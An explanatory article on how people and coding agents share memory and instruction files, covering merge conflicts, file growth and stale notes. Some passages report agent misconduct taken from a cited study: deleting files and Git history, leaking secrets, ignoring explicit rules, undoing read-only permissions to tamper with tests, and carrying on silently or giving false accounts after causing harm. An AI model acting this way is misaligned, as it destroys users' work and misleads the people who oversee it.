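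A lock makes everyone else wait while one author edits. It works only if every program checks for it, and an ordinary text editor doesn't check for an agent's locks. Locks are more practical on a server, where one program controls all access. *Letta (MemGPT)*, a set of notes on Letta's code, describes locks of this kind for Letta's stored memory repositories.

On a user's own disk, the usual substitute is to make the file read-only. One developer in Zhong and colleagues' collection used the operating system's file permissions this way to stop agents from tampering with tests. An agent that runs under the same account can normally change those permissions back. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule that denies reading a file also blocks the Edit and Write tools from changing it. Such a rule doesn't work for notes that Claude has to open and update.

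Version history lets people undo the damage, but they can only restore a version that someone recorded. Git has no copy of Priya's correction from 10:02 unless she committed it, so restoring the last commit would bring back npm. Git also doesn't track Claude's notes in the home folder, or CLAUDE.local.md if the project excludes it. An agent can also delete the history, which is stored in an ordinary folder. In one report, Claude Code did this and destroyed more than 76 commits that existed nowhere else. Committing a memory file before asking an agent to reorganize it takes a few seconds and protects against most of these losses, especially if the user also pushes the commit to another machine.

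### A clean merge with a contradiction

A three-way merge tries to keep both edits. The program compares each author's version with their common ancestor, the last version they shared, and applies both sets of changes. Suppose this is the ancestor:

```
1  Install packages with npm.
2  Store every departure time in UTC.
3  Never edit files in generated/.
4  Keep prices in whole cents.
5  Run the tests before finishing.
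```

Priya changes "npm" to "pnpm" in line 1. Claude, working from the ancestor, adds a note at the end. The program divides the file into three parts:

| Part | Ancestor | Priya's version | Claude's version | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Install packages with npm. | Install packages with pnpm. | Install packages with npm. | Install packages with pnpm. |
| Lines 2–5 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
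| After line 5 | Nothing | Nothing | If an install fails, run npm ci. | If an install fails, run npm ci. |

Only Priya changed the first part and only Claude changed the last, so the program merges their edits without a warning. The merged file has an instruction to use pnpm, followed by one to use npm when something goes wrong. Claude's note was correct when Claude wrote it, but it depended on line 1, and the program doesn't detect that dependency. The next session may follow either instruction.

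Git merges files this way. It stores complete snapshots, not changes, and works out what each author changed by comparing versions with their common ancestor. *Merging with diff3* (2017) traces the method to diff3, a Unix program that Randy Smith wrote in 1988. To try the example, a user can save the three versions as separate files and run `diff3 -m mine older yours`, with the ancestor in the middle, as GNU's manual recommends.

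The program reports a conflict based on where the edits are, not what they mean. Four lines separated Priya's change from Claude's addition, so the program didn't flag the contradiction. If the file had contained only line 1, the two edits would have been next to each other, and the program would have asked someone to choose. Contradictions are easier to miss in a longer file because the edits can be farther apart.

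### What diff3 guarantees

Programmers often assume that edits to separate parts of a file will merge without trouble. Khanna, Kunal and Pierce (2007), in *A Formal Investigation of Diff3*, worked out when this is true. They treat a file as a list of "uninterpreted atoms", which in practice are usually lines. Divide the ancestor O into three consecutive parts, and suppose that one author changes only the first part and the other changes only the last:

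O = O₁O₂O₃

A = A₁O₂O₃

B = O₁O₂B₃

If the middle part O₂ contains at least one line that occurs exactly once in each version, the merge has no conflicts and only one possible result, A₁O₂B₃. The program always matches the unique line with itself, so it takes everything above that line from A and everything below it from B. In the ferry file, lines 2 to 5 are the middle part and each of them is unique. The theorem therefore guarantees that the merge succeeds, even though the merged file contradicts itself.

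Two edits can conflict no matter how far apart they are in the file. Suppose a daily log repeats the same two lines, "Tests pass." and "Nothing new." Claude adds another pair at the top, while Priya replaces the last pair with a remark about a broken ferry. Because the pairs are identical, the program can't identify the new one and may treat it as an addition at the bottom, where it collides with Priya's edit. This is a nuisance, but the program reports the conflict and loses nothing.

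The guarantee also doesn't cover authors who each edit several parts of a file. Suppose the last section makes up more than half of a file, and Claude moves it to the top in place of the first section. Meanwhile, Priya deletes a passage from the middle. Khanna and colleagues show that the program reports a conflict even if unique lines separate all the parts and no part has changed in both versions. Agents make edits like Claude's when they reorganize their notes.

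A merge can also create duplicates. In another of the paper's examples, two people move lines 4 and 5 of a six-line file upward, one by two places and the other by one. The program diff3 accepts the first person's move and reports a conflict further down. If someone resolves the conflict with the second person's text, lines 4 and 5 appear twice. The two versions were almost the same, but diff3 compares each only with the ancestor.

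### Letta's memory repositories

Letta has built its whole memory system on Git. According to Letta's *MemFS*, every agent has its own repository of Markdown files, each with a header that describes its contents. The files in the top folder are in the agent's context window on every turn. A folder with its own MEMORY.md index stays out of the window until the agent needs it. Letta hosts the repositories of its cloud agents, and each computer where such an agent runs gets a working copy. If an agent runs only locally, its repository stays on the local machine, and the user is responsible for backups.

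After saving an edit, the author has to commit it before it counts as memory, and with a cloud agent also push the commit to Letta's server. Letta Code, the company's coding agent, periodically checks for uncommitted changes and reminds the agent to commit them.

Letta also uses Git to let several agents write at once. In what it calls dreaming, a helper agent reviews recent conversations in the background and records what may be useful later. The helper works in a Git worktree, a second working copy of the same repository, so the main agent can keep working. When the helper finishes, it merges its changes back automatically. The user can have dreaming start after a set number of messages or, as Letta's *Memory* recommends, when the main agent compacts its conversation. The `/init` command divides the user's old Claude Code and Codex sessions among several helpers.

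Automatic merging is convenient, but it could introduce the npm contradiction. If the helper starts from a copy that mentions npm, and Priya commits her correction before it finishes, Git may combine the two versions without a conflict, and nobody will look at the result. Once Priya noticed the bad line, the history would show her which commit added it. In its announcement of the system, Letta describes Git as a way to manage conflicts between agents but gives no figures on how often merges fail or go wrong.

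Letta gives its agents written instructions for conflicts that Git does detect. Letta's *syncing-memory-filesystem* describes these steps:

1. The agent tries to push its commit, and Git rejects it because the server has newer changes.
2. The agent pulls those changes. Git merges what it can and marks the passages that conflict.
3. The agent reads both sides, writes the final text and commits it.
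4. The agent pushes again.

The first step works like Claude Code's check but covers the whole repository. The third step is the weakest because it relies on the model's judgment. Its sample command replaces the entire file with the resolved text, so anything the model leaves out disappears from the current version, though it remains in the history.

A user can protect a file by putting `read_only: true` in its header. The agent isn't allowed to change a protected file or to add or remove the setting. Before each commit, a program checks these restrictions and the header's format to catch changes that the server would reject. If Priya protected the file containing her package rule, the agent couldn't change the rule back to npm by resolving a conflict carelessly. But it could still add a note to another file that contradicts the rule.

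Letta's agents can also reorganize an untidy memory. The agent first makes a backup, then starts a helper that splits large files, merges duplicates and aims for 15 to 25 focused files. diff3's guarantees are weakest for these kinds of edits. If Priya corrects a line while the helper is moving it to another file, Git may report a conflict, but it doesn't reliably apply her correction to the moved line. Restoring the backup overwrites the current memory, including any corrections made since the backup, and Letta makes the user confirm it with a `--force` option.

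Separate working copies can confuse people too. In *Lost edits / work*, a thread on Cursor's forum, an agent's edits seemed to have vanished because the agent was working in a worktree instead of the user's project folder. According to a reply, this is a known issue, and Cursor can turn on a worktree without notifying the user.

In Claude Code, each worktree has its own copy of the project's CLAUDE.md, but all worktrees of a repository share one folder of Claude's notes. Two sessions working on separate copies of the code can therefore write to the same MEMORY.md.

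### Dividing authority

Another approach is to decide in advance who may change which text. The simplest division is by file. Because Claude Code keeps CLAUDE.md apart from Claude's notes, a person and the agent rarely save the same file at the same time. But the files can still contradict each other, for example if Priya has overruled a note that was correct when Claude wrote it.

A shared file can also have separate blocks, like the one that Next.js adds to a project's instructions. Here is an invented example:

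```
- Store every departure time in UTC.
<!-- ferry-tool: start -->
- Read the guide in docs/ before changing a route.
<!-- ferry-tool: end -->
```

When the tool updates its text, it replaces what is between the markers and leaves the rest alone. Priya's line about UTC is therefore safe, but if she corrects the line about the guide, the tool will overwrite her correction the next time it runs. The markers are also only a convention, so an agent that tidies the file might delete one. The tool could then fail to find its own block and add a second.

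The third option is for the agent to propose a change and the user to approve it. In *agent-memory*, a small open-source tool, the agent's note waits in a staging area until the user reviews the diff and applies it. The tool can also merge a team's edits section by section. That should reduce conflicts over wording, but the merged sections can still contradict each other.

Review is the only one of these arrangements in which a person reads a new line before an agent relies on it. Priya could still easily miss the npm problem, because Git's diff shows only three unchanged lines on each side of a change by default. Claude's note is at the end of the ferry file, so the diff would show lines 3 to 5 but not line 1, which mentions pnpm. She would have to remember that line or open the whole file.

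People also get tired of approving an agent's actions. Zhong and colleagues list the user's review as a cause in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In one case, a user repeatedly approved deleting configuration files without reading the prompts. A team could reasonably require review for the few lines in a shared CLAUDE.md, where a mistake affects everyone, and let agents write their own notes freely. Someone who changes a shared rule should then also search the agents' notes for the old version.

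### The study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues presented their study at SOSP 2026, a leading operating systems conference. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agents. Claude Code has the most reports (97), followed by Codex (61). Most of the reports are GitHub bug reports. The study excludes cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a flaw without showing any harm.

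In the first two groups, agents most often did harm by writing to files (44%), followed by deleting them (39%) and leaking secrets (17%). Where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. Where the outcome was known, 40% of victims could not fully recover what they had lost.

These figures come from user reports, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm. Users are more likely to post about an erased drive than about one missing line in a file of notes. In the study, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately. That share would probably be much lower for lost updates, which are hard to notice and so rarely reported.

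In 56 reports, the agent didn't follow a user's instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 of them, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the context window during a long session (some reports fall into both groups). One user lost three days of work when Claude Code ran a Git command that CLAUDE.md explicitly prohibited. A line such as "Never overwrite Priya's edits" is therefore weak protection for the memory file that contains it.

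Zhong and colleagues propose to move the protection into the file system, the part of the operating system that stores files. It sees every change, whether the agent uses an editing tool or a shell command. Their Linux prototype, YoloFS, takes its name from "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without asking for approval. It has three parts:

- **Staging:** The agent's changes go to a separate store, and the real files stay as they are until the user accepts the changes. The agent can't accept its own.
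- **Snapshots:** After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier state.
- **Permissions:** The user decides which files the agent may read or change, and can adjust this as the agent works.

In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code did 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly damaged the project, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one task, by asking the user first. With it, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS cut how often the user had to step in from 0.9 to 0.4 times per task, with almost the same success rate (99% instead of 98%).

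Staging would help with memory files because it covers the whole disk, so Priya could review changes even to Claude's notes in her home folder. But the tests didn't include memory files or a person editing alongside the agent. Staging also doesn't prevent lost updates by itself. When the user accepts a session's changes, YoloFS replaces the current version of each changed file with the agent's copy. If Priya corrected CLAUDE.md after the agent made its copy, accepting the changes would undo her correction. She could notice this in the review, which compares the agent's copy with the file now on the disk and would show pnpm changing back to npm. Zhong and colleagues leave merging such edits to other systems.

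In one of the three tasks that Claude didn't correct, a setup script replaced the project's settings with default values. Claude saw the change and concluded that it looked "safe and expected". An outdated line in a file of notes would look even more ordinary, both to the agent and to a person skimming the changes.

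## Why do the files keep growing, and how can old lines be removed?

Instruction files grow because anyone can add a line in seconds, while deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there, which people soon forget. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) develops this explanation and tests it on the histories of real files. Agents, by contrast, freely rewrite and prune their own notes, and often damage them in the process.

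### How much the files grow

Chakrabarti started from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' list of repositories and split every version of the repositories' instruction files into single instructions. A program matched the instructions from one version to the next to find when each one appeared and disappeared. This produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes from 1,867 repositories.

The number of instructions in a file grew by an average of 226% over the file's life. Some fast-growing files pull this average up, and median growth among files with more than one version was only about 19%. The median file ended with 39 instructions, and a tenth of the files had about 131 or more.

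Wholesale rewrites accounted for 67.2% of all instruction removals. Chakrabarti defines these rewrites as commits that remove at least 75% of a file's instructions. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. Almost all the other removals were ordinary deletions.

Files started growing again after a rewrite. Among 52 files with a long enough history, the rewrite cut the median file by 73%, and ten commits later it was still 61% below its old size. Chakrabarti points out that the files grew by a higher percentage per commit after the rewrite (4.8%) than before it (2.8%), but they were also much smaller by then. Relative to its old size, the median file grew by about 12 percentage points in the ten commits after the rewrite, compared with 21 in the ten before.

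### Why deleting is harder than adding

Suppose an agent saves a ferry's departure in local time, and Priya adds "Store every departure time in UTC" to its memory file. She knows what the line is for because she has just seen the failure. A year later, a colleague who wants to shorten the file sees only the rule. The colleague leaves it in because deleting it might bring back a serious bug, while keeping it takes a little attention in each session.

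The colleague could test whether the line still matters, but testing lines one at a time can mislead. Suppose the file has two lines that do the same job:

- Store every departure time in UTC.
- Convert local times to UTC before saving them.

| Lines in the file | What the agent saves |
|---|---|
| Both | UTC |
| Only "Store every departure time in UTC" | UTC |
| Only "Convert local times to UTC" | UTC |
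| Neither | Local time |

Removing either line alone changes nothing, so both look useless. If the colleague then deletes both, the bug comes back. A full check has to try every combination of lines, and a file with n lines has 2ⁿ combinations. That is 4 for two lines, 1,024 for ten, and about 550 billion for the 39 instructions in the median file. If Priya had written down her reason, the colleague would only need to check whether it still applies.

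The 2ⁿ figure applies to someone who wants to be certain of finding the shortest file that works. A simpler method doesn't guarantee the shortest file, but it avoids the mistake in the example. The colleague deletes one line and leaves it out while testing the next, which shows that the remaining line about UTC now matters. This takes only one round of testing per line, but each round needs many runs because agents behave differently from run to run, and some rules matter only on rare occasions. A rule about the night the clocks change, for example, would look useless in any test that didn't involve that night.

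### The growth formula

The deletion hazard is the chance that someone removes an instruction at the next commit, given that it is still in the file. Chakrabarti models it as the chance that a maintainer can still recover the reason for the instruction, multiplied by the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. If reasons fade at a constant rate, the hazard for an instruction that is *a* commits old is:

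h(a) = s · e^(−ba)

The fitted values are s = 0.072 and b = 0.222, so the hazard halves about every 3.1 commits:

| Age of the instruction | Chance of deletion at that commit |
|---|---|
| 1 commit | 5.8% |
| 4 commits | 3.0% |
| 7 commits | 1.5% |
| 10 commits | 0.8% |

To stay in the file, an instruction has to get through every commit, so its chance of lasting forever is the product of all the chances of surviving:

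S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × … = 0.745

The hazard shrinks so quickly that this product never reaches zero. According to the model, maintainers never delete 74.5% of instructions. If they add A lines per commit, the expected size of the file after t commits is roughly:

expected size ≈ A · S · t

If each commit adds 6 lines, people would add 600 lines over 100 commits and delete 153, leaving 447 (6 × 0.745 × 100). After 200 commits the file would have 894 lines, even if the project needed no more rules than before.

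The calculation leaves out wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti counts separately, so it describes growth between rewrites, and far fewer than 74.5% of real instructions last forever. The prediction that growth never levels off also depends on how quickly the hazard falls. If it fell more slowly, the file would eventually stop growing. The slower curve that Chakrabarti tried fitted the data worse, scoring 0.29 against 0.82, where 1 is a perfect fit.

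Other explanations for the growth fit the evidence less well. Old lines are less likely to be removed than new ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people removed lines because they had gone out of date. The risk of removal falls with age even after allowing for file size, so the pattern isn't explained just by maintainers of large files having less time for each line. The idea that weak lines are removed early, leaving the good ones behind, is harder to rule out. A model based on it fitted very poorly with one estimation method but almost as well as Chakrabarti's with another (0.54 against 0.66).

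People also delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. This may be because they best remember why they wrote them, though some programmers may be reluctant to delete a colleague's rule.

### An experiment with recorded reasons

Few real instructions come with a reason. Only 0.9% of those in the collection contain a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Zarzycki used a broader measure and also found that most directives gave no reason. To test whether recording reasons would stop the files from growing, Chakrabarti adapted IFEval, a benchmark of writing instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas.

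In the experiment, a model called the maintainer has to work out a set of hidden requirements. In each round, another model writes a text using the current prompt. A program checks the text against two of the requirements and reports any failure in vague terms, such as "the response has the wrong number of sentences". The maintainer can then add instructions to the prompt or delete them. It has no memory of earlier rounds, like a new colleague who inherits a file.

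In one version, the maintainer also leaves later maintainers a comment on each instruction. The comment records the failure that prompted the instruction, a guess at the real requirement, what would disprove the guess, and guesses already ruled out. The model that writes the text never sees the comments.

After 51 rounds, prompts without comments averaged 6.6 instructions, 211.3% more than the hidden originals. Prompts with comments averaged 2.2, which was 1.4% more than the originals. Both kinds satisfied 44.0% of the requirements.

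A shorter experiment of 15 rounds tested whether the content of the comments mattered. Excess size here is relative to the smallest set of original instructions that Chakrabarti could verify:

| Comments available to the maintainer | Excess size |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Maintainers wrote them, but their successors never saw them | 35.9% |
| Comments about unrelated requirements | −0.2% |
| Comments from earlier maintainers of the same prompt | 12.7% |

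Unrelated comments made the prompt even shorter than relevant ones did, but the shorter prompt satisfied 5.1 percentage points fewer of the requirements, apparently because the maintainer deleted useful instructions too. Having to write a comment helped somewhat even if nobody read it, perhaps because it made the model consider each change more carefully.

Comments with the fixed fields brought the excess down to −6.0%, while free-form notes left it at 83.6%, almost the same as with no comments (84.1%). Adding an informal reason after a rule may therefore achieve little. It also helped to hide the comments from the model doing the writing, as Claude Code does with block comments in CLAUDE.md.

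The study is a preprint by a single author, and its main test uses writing constraints, not code. Each prompt had only two or three hidden instructions, and Chakrabarti ran the 51-round version once. Comments kept the prompts short but did not make them good. Those prompts satisfied 44.0% of the requirements, compared with 85.6% for the original instructions. The maintainer was Claude Haiku 4.5. When Claude Opus 5 took that role in a 15-round test, its prompts were 572% too long without comments and about 221% too long with them.

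A smaller test with coding conventions also favored comments. After six rounds, prompts with comments were 32.7% shorter than the originals and prompts without them were 1.7% longer, with similar satisfaction. Chakrabarti then tried 11 instruction files from real repositories that people or agents had later rewritten. A model reconstructed the missing reasons from each project's history, and another pruned the old file with or without them. Two more models judged how well an agent followed the instructions on 37 tasks:

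| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project's own rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti reports that the file pruned with comments did 17.7% better than the project's own rewrite. It did only 2.1 points better than the old file left unchanged. The more useful finding may be that pruning without reasons, whether moderate or drastic, made the files work worse.

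### What an outdated line costs

Leaving every line in place also causes problems. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an automatic checker on 356 repositories and found possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0% of them. The makers of coding agents have this problem too. In the Codex repository, Xu and Wu found that an instruction to update a document stayed in an AGENTS.md for 24 days after the document was deleted.

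Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three outdated lines from active projects and compared leaving, correcting and deleting them. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs in Claude Code, in 732 runs altogether. The table shows how often the agents used the old path:

| What the line described | Left outdated | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
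| A test command | 78 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so checking only the final result would have missed the effect of the outdated test command. With that command, Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls per run instead of 5.8. In 19 of its 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests because the folder had moved, yet the system recorded the command as successful. The agents didn't need the file location to fix these bugs, and the outdated line about it did no measurable harm.

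Deleting the test command didn't save any work either. Sonnet again needed 7.8 calls, because it had to find out how to run the tests. Correcting a line is better than deleting it if an agent still needs the information.

No agent edited the instruction file in any run. The agents used an old path in 133 of the runs where the line was outdated, but told the user about the mismatch in only 21 of them. They had been asked to fix a bug, so leaving the file alone was reasonable, but the next session started with the same wrong line.

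### How agent notes age

Agents do edit their own notes, and *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to the facts in them. Its benchmark, AgingBench, simulates 50 sessions between a user and an assistant. In the first eight sessions, the user gives the facts being tested. Later sessions add similar facts about other people and change some of the user's other details. The benchmark includes ten memory systems, one of which is a notebook that the model edits after every session, much as Claude Code edits its notes.

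Zhu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of aging. In compression, a fact disappears as the model writes or rewrites the memory. In interference, the fact is still stored, but similar ones crowd it out when the agent answers. In revision, the agent gives an old value after a fact has changed. Maintenance covers losses from an event such as replacing the model. These are the results for the first three with GPT-6 Luna:

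| Memory system | Facts lost by session 50 | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old or wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Summary rewritten after every session | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Original text with embedding search | 0% | 37 points | 54% |

Keeping everything prevents loss but makes it harder to find the current fact. The notebook did well on all three measures, but only with a capable model. With GPT-4o mini, it lost 76% of the facts. In one run, that model deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five. One of the deleted notes recorded the user's favorite cosmetics brand, and the agent later answered with the user's college roommate's brand instead.

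In another run, a summary lost the same fact more gradually. As the summary grew, the line about the brand moved toward the end, until it was 93% of the way through at session 30. The text then went over its word limit, and the program cut off the end. The last lines of an overlong MEMORY.md can be cut off in a similar way, but they stay on the disk.

To test how well models maintain memory, Zhu and colleagues switched at session 30 to a different model for writing the memory, but kept the same model for answering. When GPT-6 Luna took over the notebook from GPT-4o mini, the share of early facts that survived was 21 percentage points higher than without the switch. When GPT-4o mini took over from GPT-6 Luna, the share was 18 points lower. The results varied widely between simulated users.

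Switching to a newer model can make a memory system lose facts. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a summary from the older Haiku 4.5, the share of facts that survived fell by 22 percentage points. It fell by 64 points in a system that kept the latest session in full and summarized older ones, but barely changed in systems that stored the original text or separate extracted facts. It is sensible to back up the notes before switching models, especially if the new model is going to reorganize them.

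These conversations are synthetic, and most of the questions ask for a name or number. They don't measure how much stale notes harm a coding agent's work.

### Damage from repeated rewriting

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied notes about how to solve problems. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote notes on the lessons from correct solutions to a set of visual puzzles, then kept revising the notes. It was tested on 33 puzzles that it could solve without notes in at least one of ten attempts. Its average accuracy on these fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% with notes that had been through ten rounds of revision.

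Since the solutions were correct, the damage must have come from the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues found that the model merged lessons from different kinds of puzzles, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and tied other lessons too closely to the examples it had seen. Each new version then built on the mistakes in the previous one.

They also varied what the model could do to its notes:

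| What the model could do | Accuracy on the puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Deleting notes helped, and rewriting them did the most harm. This supports deleting a bad note entirely instead of repeatedly condensing it with others. It is also another reason to keep the original record, as SOMEM does.

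Giving a coding agent full control of its notes didn't prevent the decline. With four newer models, accuracy first rose above the level without notes and then fell. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% without notes to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps. Only Sonnet 5 still did better with notes than without them at the end. The puzzles are very different from ordinary programming, but a project's notes could also improve with helpful lessons and then get worse through careless revisions.

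### Recording reasons and dates

For lines that are still worth having, a comment can tell the next maintainer when to delete them. Here is an invented example that borrows two fields from Chakrabarti's format:

```
- Install packages with pnpm install --frozen-lockfile.

<!-- Failure: an install changed the lock file and broke a release.
     Delete if: the build server starts rejecting changed lock files. -->
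```

Claude sees such a comment only when it opens the file, so it reads this one when it is maintaining the file. The comment has to stay accurate, though, and nobody has yet tested this format over the life of a real project.

A date is easier to add but less informative. It lets a reader see that "The spring timetable goes live on 1 April" is probably obsolete by June, but not whether a three-year-old rule about UTC still matters. Zhu and colleagues told the notebook's model to add dates when they mattered, but didn't compare notes with and without dates. Dates seem most useful for facts that expire, and for choosing which lines to check first.

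### Automated audits

A program can find some outdated lines without understanding them. To find their three cases, Mehtiyev and colleagues used a script that extracted every path in a file and looked for any that had once existed in the repository but no longer did. Two coding agents then judged whether each line with such a path still presented it as current. A project could run a similar check whenever someone moves a folder, which would have caught the test command on the day the tests moved.

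Such a script can't detect that a convention has changed or that two rules are equivalent. A language model can look for both problems, and Anthropic's `/doctor` command has Claude suggest how to shorten CLAUDE.md. But the model still has to guess why each line is there, and in Chakrabarti's test on real files, pruning by guesswork made the files less effective.

Agents can also check the file during ordinary work. When given Xu and Wu's sentence about following the existing code, agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. Someone then has to correct the file, or the same reports will appear in every session.

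### Rewriting the file and moving rules out

Projects most often shrink their files by rewriting them in full, but this can remove rules they still need. In Chakrabarti's data, rewrites had removed 60% of the instructions that someone later added back.

A more careful rewrite appears in *I cut my agent’s instruction file by 62% and kept every rule*, a developer's account of a personal file that had grown from 136 lines to 465 in five months. The developer listed 62 rules and gave each one a main destination:

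| Destination | Rules |
|---|---|
| The always-loaded file | 25 |
| Procedures that load when needed | 28 |
| Software checks | 6 |
| Reference files | 3 |

Before removing a rule from the main file, the developer opened the file where it was supposed to be kept and checked that it was there. Some rules that were supposed to be in a procedure were only in private notes, and one was only in a session log. The finished file had 122 lines, and a program now rejects any version over a fixed size. The developer didn't measure whether the agent behaved differently.

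Thoughtworks' *Agent instruction bloat* (2026) recommends turning as many instructions as possible into hooks or other checks before reviewing the rest. But only 6 of the developer's 62 rules could be converted this way, and some of those still needed a sentence in the file. For example, a hook that stops the agent from sending messages may not cover a messaging tool that someone installs later.

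### Instructions that newer models no longer need

Some lines become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, it replaced a rule against writing code comments by default with an instruction to match the surrounding code. However, coding evaluations may not detect every change in behavior, and a team's private rules are harder for a model to guess than general good programming habits.

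Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (August 2026) makes a similar distinction. It recommends removing general advice such as "follow best practices", full lists of folders, formatting rules that a tool already applies, and encouragement such as "take a deep breath". Facts that a model can't reliably work out should stay, such as which old-looking folder is still in use or which test command is correct. Warnings about a bug should be deleted in the same change that fixes it.

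For each line, Microsoft suggests choosing to keep, remove, move or verify it. Applied to a longer version of the ferry site's file, the review might look like this:

| Line | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write clean, maintainable code. | Remove | It doesn't settle any decision |
| Indent with two spaces. | Remove | The formatter does this |
| Keep prices in whole cents. | Move | It applies only to tickets/ |
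| If an install fails, run npm ci. | Verify | The project now uses pnpm |
| Store every departure time in UTC. | Keep | The team chose this, and a mistake would be costly |

Microsoft then has the team try the shorter file on ordinary tasks and add a line back only when an agent fails without it. This takes much less work than testing every combination, but Microsoft gives no results. The method also assumes that failures will show up during the trial and do little harm. That is reasonable for a rule about code style, but a rule that protects customers' data should stay until someone knows why it is there and has confirmed that something else protects the data.
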